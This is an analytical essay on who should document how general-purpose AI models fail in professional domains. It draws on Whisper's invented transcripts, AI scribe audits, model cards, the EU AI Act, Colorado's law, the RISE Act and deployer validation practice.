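# Who should document how general-purpose AI models fail in particular domains

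## What a failure profile is and who could write one

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, including some that its developer (the company that trains and releases it) did not foresee. Hospitals, law firms, banks and newsrooms all use such models, which fail differently in each setting. A legal research tool may cite a court case that never existed, and a medical one may miss an emergency. A failure profile is a record of a model's failure modes, or recurring ways of going wrong, in one domain, covering how often each occurs, under what conditions, how severe it is and how someone can catch it. The failures considered here are those of ordinary professional use, not catastrophes. People who rely on a model in their work need a failure profile. The developer, the organisation that uses the model or a body that represents the profession could write one, but it is not obvious which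 of them should.

### The Whisper case

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text, in September 2022. In OpenAI's own tests it was more accurate than competing services, and other companies built it into call-centre software, voice assistants and other products. But it occasionally transcribed a sentence correctly and then added sentences that nobody had spoken.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside measurement of this. The team took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, cut them into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The interviews came from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech by people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and by a control group. Invented text, unlike a correct transcription, tends to change between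 runs, so the team picked out segments where the two runs differed and the output was longer than the speech, then checked those by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about a mixing bowl and softened butter in April, and about sticks dipped in egg wash in May.

The hand check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. These segments produced 312 faulty transcripts, and the team judged 38% of those harmful. Some described violence, some gave people false names, relatives or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or pointed to a website. The rate was 1.7% of segments for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the controls. Pauses seemed to be part of the reason, since stretches without a voice took up 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the controls. Within each group, though, the faulty segments had only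 slightly more silence than the others, so pauses made invented text more likely but didn't reliably trigger it. The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that came out the same both times.

When the team reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still failed on 12. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms produced no invented text on the same 187. The comparison favors those services, because the team had selected the segments for Whisper's failures, and the services could have failed on any of the other 12,953.

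A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo*, the model card for a later version of Whisper, warns that transcripts may include text nobody spoke, and suggests this happens because the model mixes predicting the next likely word with transcribing the audio. It recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to evaluate the model in their own domain. The card gives no rate for the invented text, and its "Training Data" section contains only "No information provided."

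Medical companies used the model anyway. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, a company that had adapted the model to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text, said it was addressing the problem, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a transcript with the conversation. Schellmann also co-wrote the Koenecke study, so the two sources are not fully independent. The report gives no error rate for Nabla's tool, and the 1.4% does not apply to it because both the audio and the model were different.

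In a reply quoted by Andrea Fox in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI said that its policies for the paid service prohibited certain high-stakes decision uses and that the model card advised against use in high-risk domains. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous about whether drafting a note that a doctor will sign counts as a "decision-making context", and a vendor will tend to choose the reading that permits its product.

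### What testers have found since

The figures above date from 2023 and the hospital story from 2024, but the defect has persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% on a different set of speechless clips and reduced it to 27.33% by altering the model's internal signals as it ran. These rates don't contradict the 1.4%, because Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings of people talking. The defect can also spread to other models. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still the recogniser that people use in practice, and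 developers have trained newer ones, such as Distil-Whisper, on its transcripts.

In medicine, attention has moved to finished products, such as AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Errors clustered in allergies and medicines, and two of the three products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. The paper also reports how much such a figure can depend on the reviewer's instructions. One AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same sample under a lenient one.

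Public bodies have found similar errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes inaccurate notes from most of the AI scribe vendors that the province had approved. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 products fabricated information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The responsible minister replied that this happened in testing and not with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the test used only two simulated conversations, which is enough to show that the errors occur but far too few to estimate how often. In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found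 that scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as medical devices.

These later results concern whole products. A wrong drug name may come from the speech recogniser, the language model that writes the note, or the vendor's template, and someone who sees only the finished note often cannot tell which.

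### Who can see what

Several parties are involved between the training of a model and a patient's record. OpenAI was the developer. Nabla was the product vendor, meaning a company that builds a specialised product on a developer's model. The clinics and hospitals that used the product were the deployers, and the clinician who signed the note was the professional. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses only two roles: "providers", who make a model available, and "deployers", who build it into an application. Under those definitions, Nabla would count as a deployer. For documenting failures, it helps to distinguish the vendor from the hospital because they can observe different things.

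| Party | What it can see | What it mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI) | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results, logs from its paid service | Use of downloaded copies; whether a given transcript was right |
| Product vendor (Nabla) | Product design: adjustments to the model, filters, what the tool stores or deletes; clinicians' edits across many customers | The developer's training data; what happened to the patient |
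| Deployer (a hospital) | Local cases, staff habits, complaints, later entries in the record | The model's training; failures at other hospitals |
| Professional (a doctor) | What the patient said and meant; how that patient fared | Patterns across thousands of notes |

What each party can document depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download Whisper and run it on their own machines, which leaves OpenAI with no logs of that use. Outsiders such as Aparin and colleagues can also work on its internals, which only the developer could do with a closed model.

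What one party sees can also depend on another's choices. Nabla chose to erase the audio, which left every clinic that bought the tool without the best evidence of error. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date their results. In a scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, the vendor supplied the data on how much physicians edited each draft, and because of technical problems, the hospital had note-level figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

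### What a profile contains

The table below is an invented example, and neither the product nor the test is real. In the example, version 3.1 of an AI scribe drafts family doctors' notes from recordings of 400 telephone consultations at two practices, and two doctors compare every note with its recording.

| Failure mode | Frequency | Conditions | Severity | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
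| Note describes a physical examination | 14 of 400 notes (3.5%) | 9 of the 14 came from the 60 calls about a rash or swelling | Serious: a later reader takes it as observed fact | Look for an examination heading in any telephone note |
| Medicine the patient has stopped appears as current | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | Patient mentions an old and a new medicine together | Moderate to serious, depending on the medicine | Compare with the prescribing record |
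| Invented sentence after a silence | 5 of 400 (1.3%) | Pauses longer than ten seconds | Varies from trivial to serious | Only by replaying the audio, so the practice must keep it |

The usual notice that a model "may make mistakes" is true of every product on the market, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. It also gives a doctor no reason to suspect one sentence more than another. A doctor who has read the first row of the specimen can check in a few seconds whether a telephone note records an examination, and a practice manager who has read the last row knows to ask whether the product keeps recordings. OpenAI's card for Whisper is more useful than the usual notice but less useful than the specimen, since it names the failure mode and suggests a cause but leaves out how often the failure happens, how serious it is and how to detect it.

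The Davis pilot comes closer to a failure profile. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5% and real but misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 2 to an electrocardiogram recorded as an echocardiogram and a 4 to an improper medication dose in the plan. They found that 5.3% of the notes had an error graded 4 or 5.

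The pilot gives the frequency and severity of failures but little on their conditions, as the survey did not record even the type of note. The physicians were also volunteers who judged their own visits, usually some hours afterwards. The editing data are relevant to detection because physicians left 14.9% of drafts unedited. Many of those may have been good drafts, since the physicians had no complaint about 68% of the ones they assessed.

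A frequency also needs its unit. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, 1.47% of which contained invented content. This rate is not directly comparable with the Davis figure of 11.5%, which counts notes rather than sentences. If a note has *n* sentences and each independently has probability *p* of containing invented content, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.0147 and 20 sentences, that is about 26%, so a vendor could report 1.47% and a critic 26% for the same product. This is only an illustration, because errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the per-note figure.

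### Model cards and system cards

The idea that a model should come with a written account of its weaknesses is older than the current models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one to two pages in nine sections, including intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test data and caveats. They mainly wanted developers to break results down instead of giving one average, reporting performance by groups of people and combinations of groups, by instrument (which camera or microphone) and by environment (poor light, say), with confidence intervals.

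One of the two sample cards covers a detector of smiles in photographs. It shows that the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. The other compares two versions of a detector of toxic comments. The early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so a card has to be updated with each release.

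A smile detector does one task, so its makers can list most of what might make it fail. That is much harder for a model used in courts, clinics and call centres. Even a carefully written model card could have missed Whisper's invented sentences. For speech recognition, Mitchell and colleagues suggested comparing word error rates, the standard measure of accuracy, across groups of speakers. But as Koenecke and colleagues point out, an invented sentence and a string of harmless mishearings can produce similar word error rates. Evaluators had to know that invention was a separate failure before they could count it. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits alongside it.

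System cards cover the product built around a model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. Its system card therefore includes filters, interfaces and data connections, and sets out intended use, data, test results and known limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with long accounts of safety tests when they release major models. Meta has 22, mostly on the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called transparency notes. There is no common format. A developer's card describes the developer's own system, such as ChatGPT. A hospital that buys a scribe from a vendor has a different system, even if it uses the same model, because it has another company's filters and templates and is used by the hospital's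 own staff.

The developer, the deployer, or a professional or sector body could write the profile for a doctor, lawyer or loan officer. The developer knows the model best, can test it before anyone depends on it, and can fix the problems it finds. The deployer can observe its own cases and staff, which nobody further up the chain can, and these affect whether a failure occurs and whether anyone notices it. A professional or sector body knows which errors are serious in its field, can compare products, and has no stake in selling a product or defending a decision to buy one.

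## The case that developers should write it

People who think developers should write failure profiles point out that only the developer knows what went into the training data and how the model changed between versions. If it sells access to the model online, it also has records of use from customers in many industries, while a hospital has only its own. It can run a test once, give everyone the result, and retrain the model if the result is bad. It also earns money from the uses that produce the errors.

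Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, groups reasons like these under four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By these principles, a legal duty belongs with whoever controls the design, can foresee the harm, gains from the product and has the means to act. But Teichmann would make companies that adapt or deploy a model manage the risks in their own setting, because they control how people use it.

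The developer's advantage is clearest when a fault needs repair. When Koenecke and colleagues reran Whisper's faulty segments in December 2023, only 12 failed, compared with 125 that had failed in both spring runs. The drop was too large to be chance, so OpenAI had almost certainly changed something, and its customers could benefit without knowing about the fault. A hospital that noticed the fault could have warned its staff or dropped the tool, but it could not have repaired the model for anyone else.

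The developer's other advantages are only partial. Its logs may show that a lawyer asked for precedents, but not that a judge later couldn't find one of them. Contracts with business customers often limit what the developer may keep or read. When people run downloaded copies of a model, the developer receives neither logs nor payment.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known theory behind this position comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than its prevention. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test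 so that a court asks which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

Calabresi's reasoning about who should pay for accidents also applies to who should write documentation, because finding out how a product fails is part of the cost of preventing harm. Suppose that 40 health systems use the same scribe. Testing it for failures that occur everywhere costs *g*, and testing it for failures peculiar to one site costs *l*. If each health system does all its own testing, the total is 40(*g* + *l*). If one party does the common testing and shares the results, the total is *g* + 40*l*, which saves 39*g*. If *g* were $100,000, an invented figure, the saving would be $3.9 million. But if most failures are peculiar to one site, the shared testing covers little of what a hospital needs to know.

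That calculation doesn't show that the developer should run the shared test. A product vendor or a medical association could run it and save the same amount. The argument for the developer also requires that the developer can run the test more cheaply than either of them or is better able to act on the result.

That premise is true of some failures and not others. In the invented scribe profile above, the sentence that appears after a silence probably comes from the speech model, so the developer is best placed to study and reduce it. The vendor is better placed to fix the physical examination recorded for a telephone call, because it knows which visits were by telephone and could remove the examination heading from those notes with one rule in its template. A doctor with the prescribing record open can notice within seconds that the stopped medicine appears as current, but has to check every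 note, while a vendor or developer would only have to fix the problem once. The developer would also have to hire doctors to judge how serious each error is. So the theory supports a developer-written profile of the model, but gives much less support to one that covers every product built on it.

The theory also depends on the cheapest avoider bearing the cost. A developer that pays nothing when an AI scribe's error harms a patient has little financial reason to look for the error, even if it could do so cheaply. The prospect of paying creates a separate problem, because it gives developers a reason not to write down their failures. Legislators have tried three ways of giving developers a reason to look for errors: an EU duty backed by fines, a narrower duty in Colorado, and a bill in the US Congress that would protect developers from lawsuits if they published documentation.

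### The EU AI Act

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act gives the developer of a general-purpose model (the "provider") two documentation duties. Under paragraph 1(a), the developer must record how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give this record to the authorities when they ask. Under paragraph 1(b), it must give vendors that build on the model ("downstream providers") information that lets them "have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and comply with their own obligations. Vendors are therefore entitled to something vaguer than the test results, which are for regulators and are the closest thing here to a failure profile.

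The developer may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and neither duty applies to open-source models unless they have "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. A vendor that builds on a smaller open model has only what the developer chose to publish.

*Annex XII*, also on the European Commission's site, lists the minimum information that vendors must receive. It covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can include it, its use policy, release date, software requirements, architecture, size, input and output formats and licence, along with instructions for integration and information about the data. No item covers limitations, failures or error rates in any domain. A developer could supply every item and still breach Article 53 if vendors could not understand the model's limits from what they received. But a regulator would have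 to base that case on one broad phrase, and a compliance department is more likely to work from the list.

Teichmann describes the duty more generously, stating that Article 53 requires developers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". That phrase isn't in the article.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a template. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or vendors, and authorities see their fields only on request. These are the fields that come nearest to limitations:

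| Field | What the developer enters | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in about 200 words | Authorities and vendors |
| Type of AI system | Either systems that can include the model or systems that should not, in up to 300 words | Authorities and vendors |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that none exists | Authorities and vendors |
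| Data curation | How the developer cleaned and processed its data | Authorities and vendors |
| Scope of the data | Domain (the form's examples include healthcare and law), geography, language | Authorities only |
| Detection of biases | Methods, if any, for addressing biases in the training data | Authorities only |

The first two fields offer a choice, so a developer can list "customer support" and "translation" as intended uses without naming any use it considers unsafe. Only the field on the scope of the data mentions professional domains, and vendors don't receive that field. A company building a legal research tool for Portugal would not learn from its copy of the form that the model had seen very little Portuguese law. The form has no field for test results or known failures.

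The Code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also lets a vendor request any further information it needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product. The developer must normally answer within 14 days. A vendor could ask how often the model invents court cases, and it would have a good claim to the answer, subject to trade secrets, if the developer has measured this. But the chapter doesn't clearly oblige the developer to measure it. The developer also need only give the answer to the vendor that asked, since signatories only have to consider making their documentation public. A hospital that buys a finished scribe is not a downstream provider, so neither it nor its doctors can make such a request.

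None of this was enforceable until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrections. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Drawing on experience of representing developers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. The office expected developers to have their documentation ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, instead dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

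Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about safety incidents. Uuk also summarises an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, calling for full enforcement of the AI Act. Its signatories want model evaluations, fines and removal from the market to follow the Commission's requests, which suggests that enforcement had not yet gone beyond asking questions. The reported questions have little to do with whether a model misreads drug names.

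Vendors can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer that has withheld information it owes them. They must identify themselves to the Commission, which promises to handle complaints confidentially. Even so, a small company whose only product runs on one developer's model may decide that a complaint isn't worth the risk.

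### Colorado's duty to deployers

Colorado's law is more direct about limitations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced a broader AI law of 2024. As IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains, the amended law drops the earlier duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. It still requires developers to give information to deployers.

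From 1 January 2027, a developer must tell each deployer what the system is for and which uses the developer knows to be harmful or inappropriate. The developer must also describe the categories of training data and the system's "known limitations", including when the deployer should not use the system. It must give instructions for monitoring and human review, and report material updates "within a reasonable time". Since the duty covers only known limitations, a company that has never tested its hiring software on applicants with foreign qualifications has nothing to disclose about them.

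The law applies to systems that materially influence decisions about a person's access to jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system should therefore get the document. A lawyer who uses a research tool won't, because the list doesn't include legal services. Most hospitals won't either. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt except in employment decisions, as are medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. An AI scribe would probably fall outside the law anyway, because drafting a note doesn't normally decide whether a patient gets care.

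The company that must write the document is often not the one that trained the model. Colorado counts anyone who sells a covered system as its developer. The maker of a component, such as the underlying model, has the duty only if it designed or marketed the component for the decisions the law covers, and not if somebody built it into a product without its knowledge. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their use policy forbids using them that way.

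Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duty, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticises the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the state's AI law in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the case could delay the new version's start date.

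### The RISE Act

The most explicit call for developers to document failure modes is in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081), which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in the U.S. Congress on 12 June 2025. Disclosure would be optional under the bill, but a developer that published certain documents would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits as long as it met the bill's conditions.

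Section 3 defines a "learned professional" as a licensed person who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment, such as a doctor or lawyer. It defines a "developer" as anyone who creates or modifies an AI product or sells it under their own name, so both OpenAI and Nabla would qualify. An "error" includes false, fabricated or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, as well as failure at a task the product is presented as able to do.

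Section 4(a) sets out the exchange. The developer is immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a learned professional uses the product to serve a client. In return it must meet these conditions:

- Before deployment it publishes a model card, which describes training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers.
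- It also publishes a model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden prompt that the model receives before a user's question, and the guidance for people whose ratings help train it. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing.
- It gives professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate domains of use.

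The third condition is close to a failure profile. It names failure modes and domains, and it is addressed to the people who have to catch the errors, whereas the European documents go to vendors. But it doesn't require frequencies, and like Colorado's duty it covers only what the developer knows. The card must include performance figures, but these only have to meet the standard of the developer's peers. If no developer tests its models on tax law, that standard requires nothing about tax law.

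Section 4(b) removes the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately choosing not to find out how a model fails. Section 4(c) gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missed update "proximately causes" a later harm, which an injured client would probably have to prove. VentureBeat (2025) left out this condition when it reported that missing the deadline would end immunity. A court would also have to decide whether the deadline applies to the document on failure modes. Section 4(c) mentions "documentation" but refers to paragraph (a)(1), which covers the card and the specification, while the document on failure modes is in (a)(2).

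Section 4(d) of the bill overrides state-law claims against an immune developer, except claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation and claims arising from use outside professional work. The bill's starting date is 1 December 2025. The last action recorded in its text is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

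An obvious criticism is that the bill moves risk onto professionals and, in part, their clients. If an AI product puts the wrong dose in a note and a doctor signs it, an injured patient can now try to sue both the doctor and the developer. The bill would shield a developer that had published its documents, leaving the patient to sue the doctor and perhaps the hospital. A doctor who had checked the note as carefully as the profession expects would not have been negligent, so the patient might recover nothing.

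*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, defends the allocation by stating that "licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". VentureBeat points out that the bill does not change existing duties of care, so a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it is liable with or without the bill. That is a fair point, but the professional would still lose a co-defendant with far more money.

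In Calabresi's terms, the bill rests on the assumption that a professional who has read about the failures can avoid them at lower cost than the developer can. This is plausible for some failures. A doctor warned about invented examinations, for example, can look for the examination heading in a note. It is much less plausible for an invented sentence when the vendor has erased the recording, because the doctor would have no way to check the sentence even after a warning. A safe harbour that applied only to failures a professional could reasonably detect would fit the theory better.

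According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had other reservations. He warned that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The first warning also applies to failure modes, because the developers with the worst results would have the most to lose by publishing and could accept liability instead.

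### Uses the developer did not foresee

Developers can object that they cannot document how a model fails in jobs they have never heard of. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, accept much of this. They argue that a developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise solely from the way a customer applies its model, unless it failed, for example, to warn of known limitations. They propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results in a system card, and that whoever adapts the model test the adapted version in its intended setting. For the risks of adapted models, they recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A failure profile has nearly the same columns, but under this division the vendor or deployer would write most of the part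 about a particular profession.

A developer can document the largest uses of its model without foreseeing every use. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial services in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026. A company that sells to hospitals can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee medical use. It could pay clinicians to write test cases and grade the answers, then publish the results by type of error. It still couldn't cover the many small and unusual uses, but that is a poor reason not to document failures in medicine.

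Colorado's law already takes this approach. It limits the developer's duty to uses for which someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system, so a developer never has to document a use it didn't expect. This limit is weak because the developer writes its own marketing and use policy. It could see from its logs that thousands of loan officers were pasting applications into a chatbot, and still have no duty to document that use for them because the policy forbade it. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" did not stop medical companies from building on it. A duty that began once a profession accounted for a certain share of actual use would be harder to avoid, at least for models that the developer runs on its own servers. Neither law has such a threshold, and the RISE Act doesn't either.

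Even in domains it markets to, a developer mostly tests its own model and products. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that testers can try to reproduce a bad output and see whether the model or a later modification caused it. With such a copy, a developer could report how often its model invents court cases when asked about Texas landlord law, but not how often a vendor's citation filter misses these cases or how often an associate at a particular firm puts them in a brief.

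## The case that deployers should write it

When a model invents a case, the law firm using it largely determines whether that case reaches a judge. The firm knows which questions its associates ask, who checks the answers and how an error could harm the client. It also owes the client a duty of care, whoever built the tool. People who want deployers to document failures argue that a deployer with this knowledge and duty should find out how the model fails in its own work.

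The expected loss per case from a model's errors is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, where *p* is the share of cases in which the model errs, *d* is the share of those errors that staff catch, and *L* is the average cost of each error they miss. Suppose two law firms use the same research tool, which errs in 2% of cases. If a librarian at one firm looks up every citation and catches 95% of the errors, 0.1% of the answers go out with an error. If hurried associates at the other firm catch only half, 1% do. A developer could publish the 2%, but only the firms can find out *d* and *L*. Even *p* will differ between them if one practises in an area of law that the model handles badly.

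Some failures arise only from what the deployer does with the output. In a letter to the federal health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model that predicted which patients at the University of California, San Francisco would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients shared a slot more often than others. The model may well have predicted absences accurately, but the harm came when both patients turned up, and a developer that tested only the predictions would not have found it. This was a predictive model rather than a general-purpose one, but a hospital can misuse an accurate summary or translation in the same way.

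### Dividing the work

Raman and colleagues have worked out in some detail what to ask of each side. They study fairness, meaning whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, and they doubt that a provider can guarantee it for every use. A model trained never to produce racist language may be useless for finding racially restrictive covenants, the old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a house. They also point out that researchers don't yet know much about how training choices affect the fairness of a product that another company later builds on the model.

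Raman and colleagues therefore ask providers to study which biases survive when someone adapts a model, or to release enough information for outsiders to do so. They also want providers to disclose which deployers they supply and in which domains. Otherwise each side can blame the other for a discriminatory result, and nobody traces the cause. A shared model can also make the same mistake about the same person in hiring, housing and education, which no single deployer would notice.

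Raman and colleagues propose that deployers disclose what people use the system for, whether anyone has modified the model, which social groups its users belong to and how it personalises its answers. Deployers could share some of this with auditors only. They should also test the system both before and after launch, because tests before launch rely on guesses about how people will use it. The tests should include real cases, which show harm in practice, and artificial ones, which can isolate a single behaviour. Deployers should have both outsiders and their own staff run the tests, since staff have better access but work under commercial pressure. Raman and colleagues would ask less of small companies, and they say explicitly that they don't mean to absolve providers.

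Not all of these arguments about fairness apply to failures in general. The argument from closeness to users does, since a hospital is as well placed to notice a wrong dose as an unfair one. It is also uncertain how a model's flaws in general will affect later products, although experiments can reduce that uncertainty. But the argument that the standard itself depends on context is much weaker outside fairness. People can reasonably disagree about what a fair hiring tool would do, but not about whether a court case exists. A developer can count invented cases without knowing anything about the firm that will use the model. It mostly can't judge how serious they would be at that firm or whether anyone there would catch them, so the deployer has the stronger claim to write those parts of a failure profile.

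Raman and colleagues count product vendors as deployers, so some of their requests would apply to companies that are not present during patient care either. A hospital that buys a finished AI scribe usually can't say how the vendor modified the model.

### How a deployer tests a model

Local validation means testing a model on the deployer's own cases, staff and workflow, before and during use. As an invented example, take a mortgage lender that is considering a tool built on a general-purpose model. The tool reads applicants' pay slips, tax returns and letters from employers, and reports each applicant's yearly income. The lender could proceed like this:

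1. It draws 300 recent applications at random. It adds 60 from self-employed and seasonal workers, whose papers are more likely to confuse the tool, and reports these separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.
2. It sets a reference answer for each file. Two underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications, work out the income without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. The number of disagreements also shows how hard the task is for people.
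3. It scores the tool's answers against the reference, sorting errors by type (counting overtime as regular salary, say, or missing a second job) and by whether they would change the loan decision. The scoring rules have to be in writing, because a strict and a lenient reviewer can get very different error rates from the same output, as Fox and colleagues found with AI scribes.
4. It compares the result with a threshold that it chose before anyone saw the scores. Here the lender will accept errors that change the decision in at most 2% of files.
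5. After launch, underwriters recheck 50 random files a month. Counting the corrections that staff happen to make would not be enough, because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.
6. Whenever the vendor changes the model or the product around it, the lender runs the stored files again and compares the answers one by one. It adds new files as its applicants change, and it keeps the whole set from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the tool to pass.

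Suppose the tool makes an error that would change the decision in three of the 300 random files. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could still be above the 2% threshold. If the observed rate stayed at 1%, the lender would need about 800 files to bring the top of the interval below 2%. Producing the reference answers takes the most time. If two underwriters each spend 20 minutes per file, 300 files take 200 hours and 800 take more than 530.

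The lender would have most of a failure profile for its own mortgage business: what kinds of errors the tool makes, how often, for which applicants, and how they affect decisions. To learn whether staff catch the errors, it would need to run another test, counting how many get through when underwriters use the tool's answers in their normal work.

### Banks and the models they buy

American banks have tested models in roughly this way for years, mostly models that predict whether a borrower will default or that flag suspicious payments. From 2011 they followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC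 issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model still has to make sure it works. Sound practice includes validating the model, with the bank's own staff or an outside firm, and understanding its design, development data and performance. The bank should keep monitoring the model and compare its outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. If it customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but they don't accept this as a reason to skip these steps.

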